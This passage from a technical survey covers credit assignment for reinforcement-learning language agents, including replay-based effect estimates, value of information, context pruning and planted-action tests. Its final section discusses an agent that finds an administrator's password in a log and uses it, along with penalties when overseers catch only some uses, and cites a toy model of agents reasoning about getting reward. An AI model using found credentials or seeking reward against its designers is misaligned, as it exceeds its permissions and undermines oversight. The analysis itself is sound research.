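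This method can give too little credit to a step that obtains something useful. Suppose we delete the token request from a successful transcript, but later lines still show the agent opening protected files. A model can still predict success because those lines imply that the agent had access, so the request gets little credit.

One can also run the edited list of commands in the real environment. The result then depends on whether the agent can react to the change. Suppose the agent discussed above, which usually gets the token later if it skips the early request, makes that request half the time. When it does, it succeeds 80% of the time.

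| Change to the episode | Success rate after the change | Apparent effect of the early request |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the request and repeat the other recorded commands | 20% | 0.60 |
| Restart before the request, rule it out for one step, let the agent continue | 74% | 0.06 |
| Restart before the request and let the agent choose again | 77% | 0.03 |

The first two rows give the effects found earlier, which are 0.6 when later actions are fixed and 0.06 when they adapt. The last row gives the advantage, which is smaller than both because half of the restarted agents make the early request anyway. Both restarts lead to the same average policy update. The first figure is ten times too large for training, but it correctly measures the effect of making tokens impossible to get.

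Deletion can also give credit to a useless habit. Suppose the agent makes a backup and then runs the job on the copied files. If we delete the backup and repeat the other commands, the job fails because the copies don't exist, so the backup appears essential. If the agent instead chooses its own commands after the backup is removed, it runs the job on the original files and succeeds just as often. Checking that every command is still valid after the deletion would reveal the problem, but it wouldn't tell us how the agent would have done without the backup.

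Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, observed this kind of adaptation in the written reasoning of four language models. They removed individual sentences, let the model continue from that point 100 times, and found that it often restated the same idea later. Sentences that stated a plan were hard to remove, but they had a large effect when no later sentence repeated them. The researchers also inserted sentences into the reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts had little effect on the final decision, while sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point changed it much more. These models were reasoning in text and not using tools, but the results suggest that an edit the model would not have produced can give a misleading estimate of a step's effect.

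### Credit for information

Some acquisitions are useful only for what they tell the agent. Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, give the example of a robot that must look at the cables inside an appliance before unplugging them, because it will have to reconnect them hundreds of steps later. They propose to credit the look by its value of information, an idea that dates from the 1960s:

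value of x = (expected return if the agent makes a later decision knowing x) − (expected return if it makes that decision without x)

In both cases the agent has all its information again after that decision. If the agent can try only one of two servers, a note naming the one that holds the file raises the agent's chance of success from 0.5 to 1, so the note has a value of 0.5. A log that the agent regularly reads but that never changes its choice has a value of zero.

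To estimate an observation's value, the method first learns action values from complete past episodes. It then trains a network to predict these values with random parts of the history hidden, and compares the best choice with and without the observation. The method only predicts the outcome without the observation, since no agent acts without it. The estimated value helps set a minimum for the learning target of the action that gathered the observation. Strauss and colleagues prove that this minimum never exceeds the action's true optimal value if all quantities are exact, but estimation errors can push it too high.

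They have not yet implemented the credit method. Their pilot experiment tested only a way of retrieving memories, trained with ordinary PPO, so it gives no evidence about credit assignment. They also restrict the method to steps that gather information, because hiding the record of a token request would make the agent unaware that it has the token, but the server would still let it in.

### TRACER: deciding what to keep

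Tool outputs soon fill an agent's context window, so some of the text has to be cut. *TRACER* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small policy to choose what fraction of each tool output to keep, for an agent that answers business questions from company databases, and leaves the agent itself unchanged. If the agent later needs text that was cut, it can call the tool again, which may use more tokens than the cut saved.

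The credit for shortening an output is

(value of the space saved) − (predicted later cost with the cut − predicted later cost if the agent keeps that output whole)

The later penalty counts repeated tool calls and total text. With the paper's weights, halving an output that makes up a fifth of an ordinary session's text reduces the penalty by 0.03. If the cut is likely to cause one more tool call, that call alone adds 0.1, so the credit is −0.07 and the policy learns to keep more text.

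During training, a learned outcome model predicts both costs, and the agent never runs the alternative. The data suit this method better here than in the case of the backup that nearly always accompanies a token. The policy draws each fraction at random, separately for each output and with a fixed amount of randomness, so the effects of different outputs stay distinguishable. But the policy rarely keeps an output whole, and the model's training data exclude the runs that kept everything, so the model must extrapolate to the case it uses as its reference.

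Lin and colleagues checked these predictions by running the alternatives. They let the agent continue from saved points in new episodes, once with the chosen fractions and once with a single output restored in full, using three pairs of random seeds. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.66 and agreed in direction 84% of the time. This is good evidence that the model captures real information about each output's effect, although about one credit in six has the wrong sign.

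The full method used 29% to 46% less text than keeping everything. A version with the same reward but no separate prediction for each output used only slightly more text in its successful sessions, so most of the saving doesn't depend on the outcome model. The model more clearly improved task success, which rose by 2.2 to 4.8 points depending on how the system shortened the text. The trained policy kept more of database results than of date lookups, which are easy to repeat.

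### Environments that cannot go back

Methods that run the alternative need to restore the environment to an earlier state, and most reinforcement learning environments offer no way to do this. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that Gym, a standard programming interface for such environments, allows a reset only to the initial state. Repeating all the earlier actions from there can recover a later state, but only if the environment responds the same way each time.

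Changing a step and observing the result is harder with live services, because a server may issue a token only once, limit the number of requests or let the token expire. An email can't be unsent, and a purchase may be final. Meng and colleagues write that live services and irreversible actions need an isolated copy or a reproducible emulator. Their tests used a local search service that always gives the same results.

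Small effects are hard to measure reliably with an imperfect copy of the environment. Meng and colleagues prove that if each replayed branch diverges from the real environment with probability at most δ, the measured contribution can be wrong by up to 2δ. If 3% of runs diverge, the error could reach 0.06, which is as large as the effect of the early token request when the agent has a second chance.

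Restoring only part of the state can cause much larger errors. Suppose a system restores the agent's transcript and files to the moment before the token request, but doesn't erase the server's record that it already granted access. The branch that skips the request then succeeds 80% of the time, just like the branch that makes it. The token request therefore gets zero credit, the same as the backup, and running more replays would not correct the error.

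## How to test whether a method separates useful acquisitions from habits

Direct testing is easier in an artificial task than in a live service, which is hard to rewind, because the task's designer can make every state restorable and decide in advance which actions matter. The designer includes both useful and useless actions, measures the effect of each by forcing the agent to take it or skip it, and compares those effects with the credit the method assigns.

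### Planting the actions

The token-and-backup task needs only a few additions. The two middle rows of the table are for an agent that already has the token.

| Planted action | Success with it | Success without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting the token | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Checking the clock, which leaves no trace in the final state | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Making a backup, which leaves copied files | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
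| Requesting the token early, when the agent usually gets it later anyway | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |

Including the clock check would expose a method that credits whatever accompanies success. Including the backup tests for the same error when the final state reveals the action, the case in which state-conditional hindsight credit goes wrong. The early request belongs in a second version of the task, where the agent has two chances to get the token.

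The test would be too easy if the agent flipped a coin for each neutral action, so the designer should also train the agent on example episodes until it makes a backup in 90% of episodes with the token and 10% of episodes without it, and then repeat the test with the token hidden from the agent's observations.

To measure an action's effect, the designer restores the state from just before the action, forces the action in one run, blocks it in another, and leaves every other choice to the agent. Zhang proves that the average difference between such runs is an unbiased estimate of the effect under certain conditions. Both runs must start from the same state, including its hidden parts, and have the same later policy, time horizon, scoring and type of randomness.

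For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the number of runs needed in each arm is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The token request needs about 7 runs per arm and the early request about 770. (The formula is rough for very small samples, and a more cautious version gives 10 instead of 7.)

Running each arm 770 times would be enough to estimate the backup's effect to within about 0.04, but no number of runs can show that it is exactly zero. The effect is worth checking even though the scoring ignores backups, because making one could still distract the agent or use up its steps.

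The test needs far fewer pairs if both runs in a pair use the same luck. If one random draw settles the outcome in both, as in the simple model of luck used earlier, the early request changes the result in 6% of pairs, always for the better, and about 130 pairs are enough. Zhang also recommends repeating supposedly identical runs, since any difference between them shows how much noise the replay itself adds.

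The closest precedent is *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for finding the steps that caused an agent to fail. It intervenes on single steps, reports the distribution of outcomes, and was checked against synthetic models with known effects. Its basic operation resamples the agent's choice from the same policy, but for planted actions, forcing the agent to skip the action takes fewer runs. If the agent requests the token 90% of the time, resampling lowers its success rate only from 0.80 to 0.74, so detecting the token's effect would take 770 runs per arm, compared with 7 with forcing.

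### Comparing credit with effects

An action's advantage is smaller than its effect, but the difference between the advantages of taking and skipping it equals the effect:

A(s, on) − A(s, off) = Q(s, on) − Q(s, off)

A fair test therefore compares the action's measured effect with the average credit for taking it minus the average credit for skipping it in the same state. The subtraction cancels any baseline that depends only on the state.

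Ranking all the steps of an episode by their credit doesn't have this property. Haiyue Zhang points out that a baseline that depends on the history can reorder the scores without changing the expected policy gradient. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) notes that its credits contain an offset that differs between decision points. A method could therefore rank steps badly and still train the agent correctly.

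Conversely, scores that look sensible step by step can teach the wrong thing. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked an existing model whether each step of an episode had made progress, and added its standardised answers to the training credit. Before training on WebShop, searches scored 0.46 on average and purchases only 0.08, because the untrained agent mostly bought the wrong products. When the method compared every step with all the others, the agent learned to browse more and buy less, although it can't succeed without buying something. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with purchases.

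Methods also use different scales, so it helps to divide each credit difference by the token's credit difference. The neutral actions should then score 0 and the early request about 0.1. The spread of the credit matters as well as its average, as GRPO's noisy credit for the backup showed.

### What existing studies measure

The July 2026 version of Zhang's survey covers 69 papers and audits 42 of them. Forty of the audited papers compare their method with one that credits whole episodes, and 39 include an ablation of the credit rule. But only 19 fully match the model, data and computing budget, only 10 repeat the training, and 21 report no measure of uncertainty. Even a careful ablation shows only that the credit rule changes the success rate, which is weak evidence that the credit is accurate.

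Zhang calls for a shared benchmark with tasks whose correct credit is computable. For agents, these tasks would contain controlled bifurcation points, states where one choice has an outsized effect on the outcome. The token request is one such choice. Adding the neutral actions would still be useful, because a method can find the decisive choice and also reward the habits around it. Zhang also proposes that researchers state in advance what result would refute their claim about credit. In the planted test, the claim could be refuted if a backup gets more than a tenth of the token's credit.

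A few studies have compared credit with real effects. Meng and colleagues used an artificial environment with known contributions, and Lin and colleagues re-ran episodes to check TRACER's predictions. The comparison is difficult in ordinary tasks. In Haiyue Zhang's replays, even with 16 runs per action, the typical uncertainty interval for a step's effect was 0.59 wide, about the size of the token's entire effect. Planting a large effect avoids this problem.

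Haiyue Zhang also tested whether credit scores can locate the step where a failed episode went wrong. Zhang restarted 30 failed episodes at the step with the lowest HCAPO-style score and switched to the alternative action that had done best in earlier replays. Success was 8.5 percentage points higher than when the agent repeated its original action, but only 3.3 points higher than when the same procedure started from a random step, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results are therefore good evidence that trying alternatives helps, but much weaker evidence that the scores identify where to try them.

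*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) compared separate credit for each turn with uniform credit on simulated retail customer-service tasks. Over five training seeds, the average success rate on 20 held-out tasks was 34% with separate credit and 40% with uniform credit. More detailed credit can evidently make an agent worse, but success rates alone don't show whether the credit was inaccurate or caused some other problem in training.

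Fan and colleagues found that the widely used training code for WebShop doesn't properly separate training from validation. About 91% of the shopping goals in a validation environment also appear among the training goals of a given group, so validation success partly measures how well the agent does on goals it has already practised. Their own method still beat GRPO on a properly separated set, but most published WebShop comparisons don't include such a check.

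### Benchmark episodes are short

Researchers tested most of the language-agent methods described earlier on WebShop and ALFWorld, with their limits of 15 and 50 steps. Zhang gives these typical lengths for agent tasks:

| Task | Turns | Word-pieces |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld and WebShop | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| WebArena (using websites) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| SWE-bench (fixing software) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
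| OSWorld (operating a desktop computer) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Zhang writes that researchers have evaluated credit-assignment methods on episodes of 5 to 30 turns, while some research agents run experiments for days. This matters because noise grows with episode length. In the token task with a single decisive choice, going from 15 steps to 100 raises REINFORCE's ratio of variance to squared gradient from about 41 to 277. A method that works on WebShop might not find the token in a long software task, and a method that barely beats GRPO on WebShop might beat it by much more on the long task.

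A short step limit can also make an otherwise harmless action harmful. In a 15-step shopping task, for example, an extra backup can leave the agent with too few steps to buy anything. The planted test should therefore have a high step limit and vary episode length by adding idle steps.

The benchmark agents also usually see only the last few steps of their history, so they rarely face the problem discussed earlier, where the transcript records every habit.

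### Less noise, same goal

Suppose a method passes the test. What would its credit change in training? Write c for the credit that it gives an action. If the average of c for a given state and action is the advantage plus some amount b(s) that depends only on the state, then

E[ c ∇ log π(a | s) ] = E[ A(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

because the b(s) part averages to zero, like any baseline. Summed over the steps of an episode, this is the policy gradient. REINFORCE, a critic with exact values and COCOA with exact coefficients all have the same expected gradient. They differ only in noise. Better credit gets the agent to the same goal with fewer episodes, and the reward still determines what that goal is.

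*Back to the Definition* (2026) argues that applying GRPO-style scoring to individual steps introduces systematic bias. It proposes estimating state values from a graph of the episodes instead, and shows that the resulting advantages approach the true advantages as the graph becomes more complete.

How much a bias matters for habits depends on its source. If a method computes credit only from returns, and the backup doesn't affect the return, then within a given state the credit is unrelated to whether the agent made the backup. The average update is therefore zero, however the method rescales the returns. A bias in such a method can give the token too much or too little weight, but it can't favour the backup. HCAPO's score depends on the action itself, so its bias towards commands the agent already prefers is more serious.

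Adding separate rewards for steps changes the goal, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge about their method. They also tried a simple rule that gave 1 point to each valid action that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier step with the same result. With this rule, the agent looked around and checked its inventory more often. After 60 rounds of training, it succeeded in 12% of validation episodes, compared with 32% for GRPO alone. Each setting had only one run, but the change in behaviour matches what the rule rewards.

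Two methods with the same expected gradient can also produce different policies, because noise changes the policy. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for this kind of training in which a solution's probability changes through selection and a random term from the batch. A neutral action's probability changes only through the random term.

In the token task, with a learning rate of 1, batches of eight episodes and exact state values as the baseline, raising the token request rate from 50% to 98% takes about 95 updates. During that time the backup rate drifts at random, and in nearly a third of training runs it would end up below 33% or above 67%. With exact advantages as credit, it would stay at 50%.

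### Why harmless habits persist

Exact credit prevents a harmless habit from growing by chance, but for the same reason it doesn't remove the habit. An agent that makes backups 90% of the time when it has the token will keep doing so.

The habit can even become more common overall. In the 90/10 example, 50% of episodes contain a backup when the agent requests the token half the time, and 88% do when it requests the token 98% of the time. The backup itself never received any credit, but it becomes more common because the agent spends more time in the situation where it has the habit.

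*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this effect with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If each response has a fixed trait score s, one update changes the average trait by

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

where ω is the factor by which the update changes the probability of a response. In the token example, the covariance is 0.38, which is the whole rise from 50% to 88%. The paper also kept the rewards fixed in a toy model and varied only which responses had the trait. The reward followed the same course each time, while the trait did not. For the planted test, this means tracking how often the agent makes backups when it has the token, since the overall rate can rise even with perfect credit.

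Training will remove the habit only if the backup is penalized. If a backup takes one extra step and the discount is 0.95, the expected return of an agent with the token falls from 0.80 to 0.76. Accurate credit will then discourage the backup, which has an effect of −0.04, but about fifteen times more slowly than it teaches the agent to request the token. The same kind of discount, which may also have shortened HCAPO's episodes, would discourage a useful acquisition that takes one step and raises success from 0.77 to 0.80.

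A discount also has no effect in failed episodes, since a reward of zero stays zero. This may help explain why the fully trained GRPO and GiGPO agents in Fan and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments still revisited places more often than they went to new ones. In the failures the paper illustrates, they wandered until the 50-step limit. A fixed penalty per step would apply in failed episodes too.

Fan and colleagues' progress scores cut idle actions from 23% of steps to 3%. But the researchers had instructed the scoring model to answer "false" for steps that accomplish nothing. The agent wasted fewer steps because training penalised waste directly, so the result doesn't contradict the argument that more accurate credit for the outcome would have left harmless habits in place.

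Many training setups also include a small penalty for moving away from the original model. This limits random drift but protects any habits the original model had.

### Actions the agent almost always takes

The average update to a yes-or-no choice is the action's effect times p(1 − p), where p is how often the agent takes the action. At p = 0.99, the update is about 25 times smaller than at p = 0.5, so even a habit that lowers the return is hard to remove once the agent nearly always takes the action.

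A habit also leaves few alternatives to compare it with. If eight agents each make a backup 99% of the time, all eight do so in 92% of groups. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles a state that occurs only once by comparing its return with those of all steps in the task's group. This provides a training signal, but it no longer compares alternatives in the same situation.

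Forcing the agent to take or skip the action solves the measurement problem. Detecting an effect of 0.06 takes about 1,540 forced runs in total, whereas an agent that skips the action only 1% of the time would need about 42,000 ordinary episodes to provide the same evidence. The equivalent in training is to make the agent skip the action more often than it otherwise would, which makes some episodes worse if the action is useful.

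The factor p(1 − p) is just as small for a useful action that the agent hardly ever tries. In a post on its toy models of initialisation effects, the research group Geodesic calls such dynamics "rich-get-richer" because behaviours that are common at the start have an advantage. Good credit assignment helps an agent learn from a rare token request only after the agent has made one.

### Acquisitions that nobody wanted

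Suppose the agent finds an administrator's password in a log file, and using it raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8. This effect of 0.6 is the same as that of requesting the token, so an accurate method must give both actions the same credit. Reducing noise therefore speeds up learning to use the password as much as learning to request the token.

This follows from the mathematics, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model of a related case, in which an agent may learn to reason explicitly about how to get reward. In the model, this reasoning comes to dominate if training is diverse enough, even when it is rare at first. The model concerns what reward selects for and doesn't compare more and less accurate credit assignment.

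Accurate credit can also help the designers. If using the password gains the agent 0.6 but incurs a penalty of 0.7, its effect becomes −0.1, and a good method discourages it sooner than a noisy one would. But if the designers catch only one use in ten, the penalty must exceed 6 to outweigh the gain, and such a rare, large penalty makes the training signal noisier again.
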